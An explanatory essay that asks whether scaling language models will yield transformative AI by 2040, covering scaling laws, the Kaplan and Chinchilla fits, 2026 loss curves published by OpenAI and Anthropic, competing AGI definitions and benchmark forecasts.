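# Will scaling language models be enough to reach transformative AI by 2040?

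## The question and its terms

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that learns to predict text. Since about 2018 these models have improved as their developers multiplied the computing power and text used to train them, and some researchers concluded early on that these increases explained most of the improvement. If they are right, further increases might produce AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Their opponents expect the approach to fall well short of that. The question's 2040 date comes from *Will scaling work?* (2023), in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave the approach a 70% chance of success by then.

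People who accept the same evidence can still give different answers, because "scaling" and "transformative" both cover a wide range of meanings.

### Making a language model

Developers first split a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, into tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. The model is a neural network, a long series of calculations whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given a stretch of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During pretraining, the first stage, a training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually followed and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The model's loss is its average error on text it was not trained on.

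*The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, explains step by step why learning to predict text might teach a network more than spelling, measuring error in bits per character. Guessing blindly gives an error of 8 bits. A model that has learned how often each letter occurs gets down to about 5, and one that has learned which words exist reaches 3 or 4. Learning which words tend to appear together brings the error below 3, and near 2 the model's sentences start to make sense. After that, more advanced skills reduce the error by smaller amounts. A model that always chooses the right pronoun for "Janelle" beats one that picks "he" or "she" at random by less than 0.02 bits per character. By Gwern's figures, people reach roughly 0.7 bits, which was more than 0.4 below a good model at the time. The gap reflects abilities such as remembering that a character died ten sentences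 ago, or knowing what a freezer does to ice cream.

After pretraining, a model continues text, which is not quite the same as solving problems, so developers next use reinforcement learning. They give the model problems with checkable answers, mostly in maths and programming, let it make many attempts, and adjust its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Patel, interviewed in Limitless' *Dwarkesh Patel* in July 2025, described the recipe that the Chinese company DeepSeek published for its R1 model, in which developers show the model some worked solutions and then have it try the remaining problems on its own. Reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. It therefore builds on pretraining and cannot easily replace it. Models trained this way can also reason at length before they answer, which gives developers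 another way to use computing power, known as inference compute.

### Four readings of "scaling alone"

Scaling a model means giving it more parameters and training it on more tokens. Compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training, grows roughly with the product of the two. Patel gave Limitless an estimate that the compute behind leading models had grown about fourfold a year for a decade, or tenfold every twenty months.

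As models were scaled up during that decade, researchers also adopted a new network design, the transformer, and made many smaller improvements to it, and chips got better. The record therefore shows the combined effect of scaling and these other changes, and "scaling was enough" could refer to any of four claims.

1. Reading 1: more pretraining compute and more text are enough, with the methods fixed as they are.
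2. Reading 2: the same, plus reinforcement learning and inference compute, which developers can also scale up.
3. Reading 3: the same, plus ordinary progress in algorithms and hardware, of the kind the field has produced every year.
4. Reading 4: the same, plus research that AI systems do themselves, so that each generation of models helps to build the next.

Each reading contains the one before it, so success is at least as likely under each reading as under the previous one. But evidence about one reading does not always apply to the others. Patel took GPT-4.5, a model OpenAI had made mostly by scaling up its existing method, as a sign that pretraining was plateauing, but also said that reinforcement learning was working. The first observation counts against reading 1, while the second supports reading 2. A sceptic who cites the plateau and a believer who cites the progress in reinforcement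 learning therefore do not contradict each other, though they will often think they do.

The boundary of reading 3 is vague. A technique that halves the cost of training is clearly ordinary progress, while a machine that learned from experience with no pretraining on text clearly would not be. Changes such as continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after training has ended, are harder to classify. If developers achieve it by adding a component to a language model, believers will call it scaling plus engineering and sceptics will call it the missing breakthrough. A workable rule is that the result falls under reading 3 if it is still a large network that owes most of its ability to pretraining on human data, though some cases will remain disputed.

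### Transformative AI and AGI

The standard definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he defined it roughly as AI that causes a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy stressed in a separate note that it meant something far larger than what people usually mean by a "4th industrial revolution".

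That leaves a lot to judgement, so Karnofsky added a more detailed version, which AI could meet in any of three ways. The first is to do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. The second is to perform, at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages in 2016. The third is for an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, to drive the transition directly.

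The rough definition concerns effects and the detailed one mostly concerns abilities, so the choice between them can change the answer to a question with a deadline. If a company builds a system in 2039 that could do most paid work, transformative AI has arrived by 2040 under the detailed definition but not under the rough one, since factories and offices will have barely begun to reorganise.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability alone. Most forecasters use the term loosely to mean AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as people. AGI overlaps with transformative AI, but the two are not the same. Karnofsky pointed out that a system with superhuman skill in a few branches of science could transform the world while lacking many ordinary human abilities.

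More precise definitions differ. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report on remarks to the Financial Times, gives two. OpenAI has defined AGI as AI able to do most economically valuable cognitive work, and Google DeepMind has defined it as AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked its panel about a standard that is stricter in another way. The system must beat a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

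Some people think AGI came years ago. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, distinguishes the range of tasks a system can do from how well it does them. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman, but only at arithmetic. The first large language models were general, though barely articulate, which is why Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, dates AGI to them.

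These differences began to matter in practice in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. Neither gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted, and no test is generally accepted. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, replied that Astra did not seem to meet even OpenAI's own definition.

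The wording of a question can affect the forecasts people give. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some respondents, chosen at random, gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as unaided machines being able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others gave dates for "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

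| What the researchers had to date | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

*High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a LessWrong post, explains that an occupation is just a large and complicated task, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation of labor should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but respondents put it 69 years later. The same community gave not far below an even chance by 2040 when asked about tasks, and little more than one in ten when asked about occupations. Respondents were randomly assigned a wording, so the two groups probably didn't hold different views about AI. It is safer to conclude that most respondents had no settled forecast, and that two AGI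 dates can't be meaningfully compared without reading both definitions.

### Where the debate comes from

The idea that computing power matters more than cleverness is older than language models. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, drew it from seventy years of AI research. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Two decades later, search also succeeded in Go, combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods that did much more computation beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract, and computer vision followed a similar pattern. In each field, building in human knowledge helped at first, but progress then plateaued, and general methods that could use more computation eventually won. Sutton named search and learning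 as two methods that seem to scale without limit.

Believers in scaling cite this essay constantly, sometimes for more than it supports. Sutton described which research succeeds over decades, gave no dates, and left researchers free to keep inventing better ways to search and learn. That fits reading 3 much better than reading 1. The essay also ends by asking for systems that can make discoveries rather than contain what people have already discovered. A network trained on the internet's text could be either kind of system.

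Gwern turned the general lesson into a thesis about neural networks after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 had much the same design as its predecessor but more than a hundred times as many parameters, 175 billion in all. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability nobody had built in. The "strong scaling hypothesis" is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks on varied data, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all of that data. Gwern contrasted this with a weak version, attributed to DeepMind, in which researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece and scale each piece.

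Gwern's proposed mechanism starts from the observation that networks are "lazy". A small network with little data will memorise sums, because a table of answers is easier to learn than addition. With enough data, the table grows so large that a circuit that does addition becomes the easier way to predict the answers. Gwern suggested that reasoning might emerge for the same reason.

The essay acknowledges its weak points more openly than its reputation suggests. Gwern had long seen the argument as a kind of magic trick, since many methods solve AI in theory but need an impossibly large computer in practice. Gwern also worried that the world might not contain enough text, and that models might keep absorbing surface facts without ever learning to reason. Gwern's view changed because GPT-3 worked and the trend had not bent, though this is a stronger reason to expect the next step than the tenth.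 Gwern writes "I don't know" about what a further fall in loss would bring. Two years later, in *Scaling hypothesis revisited*, Gwern reported that the curves still had not bent.

Patel's essay, from December 2023, presents the dispute as a dialogue between two invented characters, Believer and Skeptic. They argue first about data. Skeptic says the world is running out of good text and that an AI able to write a scientific paper might need 100,000 times more than is available. Believer answers that models will generate their own training material. Next they debate whether scaling has worked so far, and disagree over whether benchmarks measure intelligence or memory. They then debate whether predicting text requires understanding the world or only compressing what others have understood. Patel then drops the characters and gives a verdict. In an appendix, he also considers whether models can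 learn from a single insight as people do and whether the evolution of primate brains was a case of scaling.

Patel put 70% on the claim that "scaling + algorithmic progress + hardware advances will get us to AGI by 2040", and 30% on Skeptic being right that language models, and "anything even roughly in that vein", will not get there. He later lowered the first number to 60% in the Limitless interview. As worded, the 70% estimate applies to reading 3 and does not imply odds as high for reading 1. Patel thought the models had no hope if synthetic data and self-play failed, which comes close to abandoning reading 1. Reading 4 is also relevant, because Believer's story ends with millions of model copies improving their successors.

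Patel's two probabilities add up to 100%, but the two outcomes do not cover every case. Scaling might succeed in 2045, or a quite different method might produce AGI in 2035. Leaving out both possibilities makes sense only given a particular view of what happens if scaling fails.

### Why 2040

On that view, if scaling keeps working, AI that can automate most cognitive labour should arrive by 2040 "or much sooner". If it doesn't, the path becomes "much longer and more intractable". A graph of the forecast's probability by year would have one peak in the near future, a long dip, and another peak at some distant and uncertain date.

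The dip comes from the speed of the current build-up. Compute cannot grow fourfold a year for long, and Patel told Limitless that limits on energy, chip-making capacity and share of GDP would stop it by 2028, or 2030 at the latest. Until then the field advances every year. Afterwards progress depends much more on new ideas, which arrive slowly. Skeptic notes that it took more than twenty years to get from the LSTM, an earlier kind of network for handling text, to the transformer, and argues that overcoming a shortage of data would take a bigger leap than that. Because 2040 falls in the dip, moving the deadline to 2037 or 2043 would hardly change the answer, so the question is almost entirely about whether the method works.

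The word "nearly" matters here. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, using a strict definition of AGI and assuming it arrives before 2100, gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Those dates suggest a broad slope with no dip, though summarising many forecasts can hide a dip that individual forecasters expect. The dip is also doubtful because, if scaling stalls just short of AGI, researchers will still have the data centres and models good enough to help look for whatever is missing. Reading 3 could then fail in 2030 and reading 4 succeed a few years later. Patel's long second path is most plausible if language models stall early, while they are still too weak to be much use in research.

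## How training compute predicts a model's loss

Gwern's case for scaling relied on curves that had not bent. The usual formula for those curves predicts a model's loss from two numbers, its size and the amount of text in its training:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, a, b and E by training many models of different sizes and fitting the equation to their losses. The term A/N^a is the error from the model being too small, and B/D^b is the error from too little training text. These terms shrink as N and D grow, leaving E, the irreducible loss. E is above zero because nobody can always know what a writer will put next.

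*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how to calculate the loss. Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 10% gives 2.30. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these values over all the tokens in a test text. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is easier to picture. A perplexity of 7 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as the roll of a fair seven-sided die.

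### Two laws and a correction

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published the first widely used scaling laws in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that loss fell smoothly as model size, data and compute increased, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude, and that details such as the network's depth mattered little by comparison. Ten times as much compute, used optimally, cut the loss by about 11%. Their basic formulas had no term for irreducible loss, though they noted that the curves would have to flatten eventually.

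"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also used the fit to recommend that a developer with ten times the compute make the model about five times larger and train it on less than twice as much text. GPT-3 was likewise large relative to its training data, which had only 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two per parameter.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different conclusion in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, so that ten times the compute means about 3.2 times as much of each. To test this, they built Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat DeepMind's earlier model Gopher on almost every test. Gopher had used about as much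 compute, with four times the parameters and about a fifth of the text.

Hoffmann's team blamed the disagreement on how Kaplan's team had set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian et al., 2024) reproduced the older law and found other causes, including how Kaplan's team had counted the compute in the network's last layer and settings that did not suit every model size. The trend was very regular across many orders of magnitude, but it still led to bad advice because its exact slopes depended on how well the researchers had tuned their runs.

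The constants in Hoffmann's formula needed correcting too. *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) recovered much of the original data from a figure in Hoffmann's paper and found that the published constants did not fit it. The stated margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs. DeepMind's team later confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early.

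| | E | A | a | B | b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.35 | 2,085.4 | 0.37 |

The two sets of constants give similar losses for models of the size that DeepMind trained. For Chinchilla, the original constants give 1.94 and the corrected ones give 1.97. Their values for the loss floor differ much more, and no experiment has come near that floor.

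### What a hundredfold increase buys

With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's size term is 0.081 and its text term is 0.075. Adding the floor of 1.817 gives a predicted loss of 1.974. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so using 10 times the parameters and 10 times the text requires 100 times the compute. These increases divide the size term by 2.23 and the text term by 2.32, which lowers the predicted loss to 1.886.

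The table repeats the step, starting with a model 10,000 times cheaper to train than Chinchilla.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss | Gain from the last 100× | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 billion | 14 billion | 6 × 10^19 | 2.627 | | 13.8 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 6 × 10^21 | 2.173 | 0.454 | 8.8 |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10^23 | 1.974 | 0.199 | 7.2 |
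| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 6 × 10^25 | 1.886 | 0.088 | 6.6 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 6 × 10^27 | 1.848 | 0.039 | 6.3 |

Each hundredfold increase in training compute lowers the loss by less than half as much as the one before, but it always removes about 56% of the loss that remains above the floor. Sceptics are right that returns diminish sharply in absolute terms, and believers can fairly call the constant proportion an unbroken trend. The formula doesn't show which description matters more, because it has no term for the value of a given fall in loss.

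The formula shows why the supply of text matters so much. If Chinchilla's developers had kept its 1.4 trillion tokens but made the model infinitely large, the size term would have been zero and the loss would have been 1.892. That is slightly higher than the loss of the model with 10 times the parameters and 10 times the text.

All of this assumes that the training method and the kind of text stay fixed, so it is evidence about reading 1. It supports the modest part of that reading, that more compute and text reliably lower the loss.

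### The forecast of GPT-4's loss

A correct forecast is more impressive than a fit to finished models, and OpenAI reported one in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Its researchers trained a series of small models by the same method as GPT-4, using at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a curve with an irreducible term to their losses. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at partial results, they used the curve to predict its final loss very accurately.

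OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average error in predicting tokens of the company's internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. It did not derive from this number what GPT-4 would be able to do. In the same report, OpenAI separately forecast how often GPT-4 would solve some short programming problems, based on models with at most 1/1,000 of the compute, and acknowledged that other abilities remained hard to predict. OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's size, training data and compute, so nobody outside the company could check the curve or extend it to the next model.

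Even so, this is probably the best single piece of evidence that the law holds at the frontier, because the loss matched the curve's prediction after compute grew by four orders of magnitude with the same method.

### The curves published in 2026

For more than three years after that, the leading companies published almost nothing about their models' losses. Then, on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposes loss as a common measure of progress that developers could use in shared safety standards. Pachocki argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data.

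The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models have since gone below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70.

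A fall in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 lowers perplexity from 2.69 to 2.14. The typical probability given to the correct next token (a geometric mean) was 37% for GPT-3.5, at a loss of 0.99, and 47% for the model at 0.76. At 0.69 it would be 50%. These losses are far below those in the table above because code is much more repetitive than ordinary prose, so the two sets aren't comparable and Hoffmann's floor doesn't apply to OpenAI's numbers.

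Two days later the evaluation group METR fitted two straight lines to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. METR's range for that multiple is four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written summary on a Swedish news site.

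Anthropic followed on 4 December, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study, published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw drawbacks in using it to set limits on development. One drawback is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but very different capability scores. The 2026 curves are therefore not evidence for or against the second ingredient of reading 2.

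### Why OpenAI's curve steepened

Both companies plotted loss against date, whereas a scaling law relates loss to compute, so the steeper line does not prove that scaling is working better than ever. Raschka welcomed the data as confirmation that pretraining had not plateaued, but wanted to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that chart, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs and how much from better methods or better training text.

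The formula gives a reason to doubt that scaling alone caused the break. If compute grows by the same factor every year and nothing else changes, loss falls by less each year, as in the table, so the curve of loss against date should flatten. It can steepen only if compute begins to grow faster, the methods or data improve, or the measurement changes.

METR's headline figure suggests that progress really has sped up. If so, it matters a good deal, because a developer would get from 0.76 to 0.69 in about five months at the new pace, compared with about three years at the old one. But the old pace, a slope of 0.022 a year, is an odd baseline because it averages one big step and a long flat stretch. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was a fall of 0.08, about as much as METR's first line falls in three and a half years. Progress then nearly stopped. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity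 As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

The LessWrong user gw bases the rival explanation on that flat stretch. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that this was widely known. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated research in one go, and then used computing power that had built up in the meantime. gw doesn't claim to know this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out.

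GPT-4.5, a large model from early 2025, fits this account. Don't Worry About the Vase puts its loss close to that of GPT-5.5, which came after improvement had resumed. OpenAI could evidently reach a lower loss by building a bigger model, but then went back to base models with higher loss. GPT-4.5's loss had fallen roughly as a scaling law would predict, so the plateau Patel saw was not in loss. Any disappointment must have been about how useful the lower loss made the model.

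Anthropic's curve is the best check available, since gw's explanation applies only to OpenAI. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, and that this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A weaker speedup at Anthropic, which hadn't stalled, is what we would expect if OpenAI was catching up. But any speedup at Anthropic suggests that catching up isn't the whole explanation. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

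The philosopher Toby Ord raised the possibility that the shape is an artefact of measurement. The choice of test set could be one cause. OpenAI measured loss on code, and recent models train on more code than older ones did, which can make them better at predicting code without making them better at anything else. Patel and Han (2026) avoided a similar problem in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* by using benchmarks instead of loss. They were training models on text collections from different years, and loss on a fixed dataset would not have compared them fairly.

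Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* partly tests the worry. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the loss of their base models on code, web text and miscellaneous material, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measures agreed closely, and the results changed little depending on which one Ivanov used. This makes a pure code effect less likely, but it can't rule one out for OpenAI, whose training mix is secret. The agreement was also weaker between individual datasets, which is a concern because OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small.

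A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could also distort the curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while GPT-4o used one with about 200,000. A larger vocabulary usually divides the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If a model's total error on a 1,000-token passage is 910, its loss is 0.91 per token. If a new tokenizer splits the passage into 950 tokens and the model predicts the text equally well, the loss rises to 0.96 per token. Ivanov avoided this problem by putting every loss on a scale that does not depend on the tokenizer. Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that OpenAI may not have done so.

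If OpenAI did not correct for the change of tokenizer in 2024, GPT-4o and its successors look worse relative to GPT-4 than they should, and some of the stall in 2024 and 2025 is an artifact of the switch. That could make the first line too flat and so exaggerate the ratio between the two slopes. But the switch can't explain the drop in 2026, because the models that show it all use the newer tokenizer.

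The most likely explanation is that OpenAI was mostly catching up, with some real acceleration that the ratio of seven overstates. General measures of ability are consistent with this. Techkoll reports that METR found no matching break in them in 2026, and *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) finds that they had already sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024. A pure catch-up should fade once OpenAI has used up its backlog of research and computing power, so another year of data would distinguish it from real acceleration better than any further analysis of these 13 points.

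Either way, the curves are mainly relevant to reading 3, which includes ordinary progress in methods. They are good evidence that pretraining still has room to improve, but weak evidence that more compute would have been enough without better methods.

### What a model at the floor could do

Lower loss matters only if it eventually makes models more useful. Patel has argued that it must, because a model at the irreducible loss, E, could automate most cognitive work. If E is the true unpredictability of human text, a model that reaches it has learned everything that the earlier words reveal about the later ones. Its writing would then be statistically indistinguishable from people's. People do much of their cognitive work in text, including research papers, legal advice and computer programs, so a model that could continue any of these as the writer would have could presumably do that work.

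Barnett and Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI turned this idea into a calculation in *The Direct Approach* (2023). The gap between a model's loss and the floor measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge that a machine wrote the text. With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's gap is 0.157, so the judge would need about 30 tokens on average to reach odds of 100 to 1. For the model with 10,000 times Chinchilla's compute, the gap is 0.030 and the judge would need about 150 tokens, roughly the length of a long paragraph.

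A scientific paper might be 10,000 tokens long. To keep the judge below the same odds over a text of that length, the gap would have to fall to about 0.0005, and the formula implies this would take about 14 orders of magnitude more compute than Chinchilla used. At the fourfold yearly growth that Patel described, developers would reach that amount in the mid-2040s, but Patel expects that growth to end by 2030. If automating research required text this close to perfect, reading 1 would fail by its own formula, because developers would not have enough compute by 2040.

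Transformative AI probably doesn't require a model whose writing an ideal judge couldn't tell from a human's. Such a judge notices statistical quirks that have no effect on whether a paper is any good, which is why Barnett and Besiroglu treated their method as giving an upper bound on the training compute needed. An employer wants correct work and doesn't care if it is recognisably a machine's. Reinforcement learning can also make a model more useful without bringing its loss any closer to the irreducible minimum.

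The argument also assumes that the fitted E is accurate and that it equals the true unpredictability of language. Researchers get E by extending a fitted curve far past the data, and the correction to Hoffmann's constants moved it from 1.69 to 1.82. That shift is larger than the whole gain from giving Chinchilla 100 times the compute. The fitted E is also the limit for one family of networks, trained in one way on one mixture of text, and a better design might go below it. A network that reached its own family's E could still miss patterns that a person would see.

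Inferring a model's abilities from its loss also assumes that the average reflects how well the model predicts the tokens that matter. Most tokens in a proof are routine, and the few that contain the idea hardly affect the average. Gwern used much the same fact to argue for scaling, but it can also count against scaling. If the valuable tokens are rare, a model can get very close to the lowest achievable loss while still failing on them, and the remaining error takes the most compute to remove.

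Human skill at next-token prediction is a misleading milestone for a model's loss. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people did worse at guessing the next token than even a small version of GPT-3, which could not do an office job. People are poor at predicting someone else's sentence, but whoever wrote it knew what it was for, and often worked it out over days in notes and conversations that never reached the internet. A model with the lowest possible loss would have learned to continue the finished text. Whether it would also have learned to do the work behind that text depends on how much of the work can be inferred from it.

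## Whether lower loss has brought the abilities forecast

Nobody has a formula that predicts a model's abilities from its loss. Pachocki could say which loss corresponded to groundbreaking mathematics only after that mathematics had happened. Don't Worry About the Vase records that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Forecasters did make dated predictions of benchmark scores and, less precisely, of what people would use AI systems for.

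### Why smooth loss gives uneven abilities

Suppose a question has a 20-token answer, a model gets each token right with the same probability, and one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. At 80% per token, the model answers 1% of questions correctly. At 90% it answers 12%, at 95% it answers 36%, and at 99% it answers 82%. The loss falls steadily as per-token accuracy improves, but the score stays near zero until that accuracy reaches about 80%, then rises steeply.

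Researchers reported in 2022 that some abilities seemed to emerge suddenly in large models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, and showed that they mostly disappeared under measures that gave partial credit. Forecasters can extrapolate these smoother measures, but partial credit doesn't help an employer much, because a program with one wrong line may not run at all.

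Long tasks behave in a similar way. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, treats a long task as a series of steps that must all succeed. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it will finish a 69-step task about half the time. At 99.5%, it will finish a 138-step task equally often. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task the model can finish half the time, so if the error rate kept falling by a steady percentage, that length would grow exponentially.

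How well a forecaster can predict benchmark performance depends on how much of the set-up is held fixed. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed published data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that benchmark performance followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes to the set-up could alter the trend completely. Krajewski and colleagues at Apple had more success in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), where they fitted accuracy directly to training compute instead of using loss. Their models had up to 17 billion parameters and a fixed ratio of text to parameters. So a developer that sticks to one recipe can probably forecast its next model's scores on familiar tests, while an outsider comparing different recipes often can't.

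Average performance across many tasks is also easier to predict than performance on a single task. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, Owen (2024) extrapolated over a tenfold increase in compute. The predictions were off by about 6 percentage points for the average across a collection of hard tasks, but by about 18 points for individual tasks.

Ivanov measured how much of recent progress came with lower loss. In the 19 open models, loss and release date together explained 90% of the variation in a general ability score. But at a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. About half of the progress (range 35% to 75%) therefore happened without any fall in loss, and that half can't be evidence for reading 1. The share may differ at the leading companies.

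### The tests that Skeptic chose

Patel's Skeptic was unimpressed by benchmark scores in 2023. Models did well on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, but Skeptic thought the test mostly rewarded memorised facts. On SWE-bench, which required fixing real software issues, GPT-4 scored 1.7% and Claude 2 scored 4.8%.

SWE-bench consists of 2,294 real problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80.9% of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that human programmers had checked for fairness. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this subset in February 2026, after auditing 138 of the problems that its models often failed and finding faulty tests in at least 59% of them. It also found signs that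 leading models had been trained on solutions to the problems.

The 2023 and 2025 scores aren't strictly comparable, because the later problems were more cleanly selected and the 2023 models had to write their changes in one go, without running any code. Yang and colleagues found in *SWE-agent* (2024) that GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.3% of the problems when it only received the relevant files, and 12.5% when it could search the project, edit files and run code, even though its loss was the same in both cases.

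Skeptics had a better case on MMLU. *MMLU-CF* (Zhao et al., 2024) introduced a new version with questions designed to be absent from training data, and GPT-4o scored about 73% on it, against 88% on the original. Some of the gap may be due to harder questions. By then MMLU could measure little further progress anyway, since *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that 6.5% of its questions contained errors.

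Skeptic was partly right about memorisation, but the test meant to expose it was useful for only about two years. The improvement on SWE-bench is good evidence for readings 2 and 3, because it relied on reinforcement learning and on software that lets models act. We can infer much less from it about reading 1.

### Dated forecasts and their outcomes

Lukas Finnveden came closest to deriving a forecast of abilities from scaling. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) plotted the benchmark scores of GPT-3 and its smaller versions against their loss, fitted S-shaped curves, and used OpenAI's scaling laws to work out how much compute higher scores would need. Finnveden added GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 to the charts in 2023.

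Other forecasters relied more on judgment. In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid a forecasting company's participants to predict the best scores on MMLU and on MATH, a set of competition problems. The same month, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story. He later led *AI 2027* (2025), a more detailed scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research. His team graded its first predictions in early 2026.

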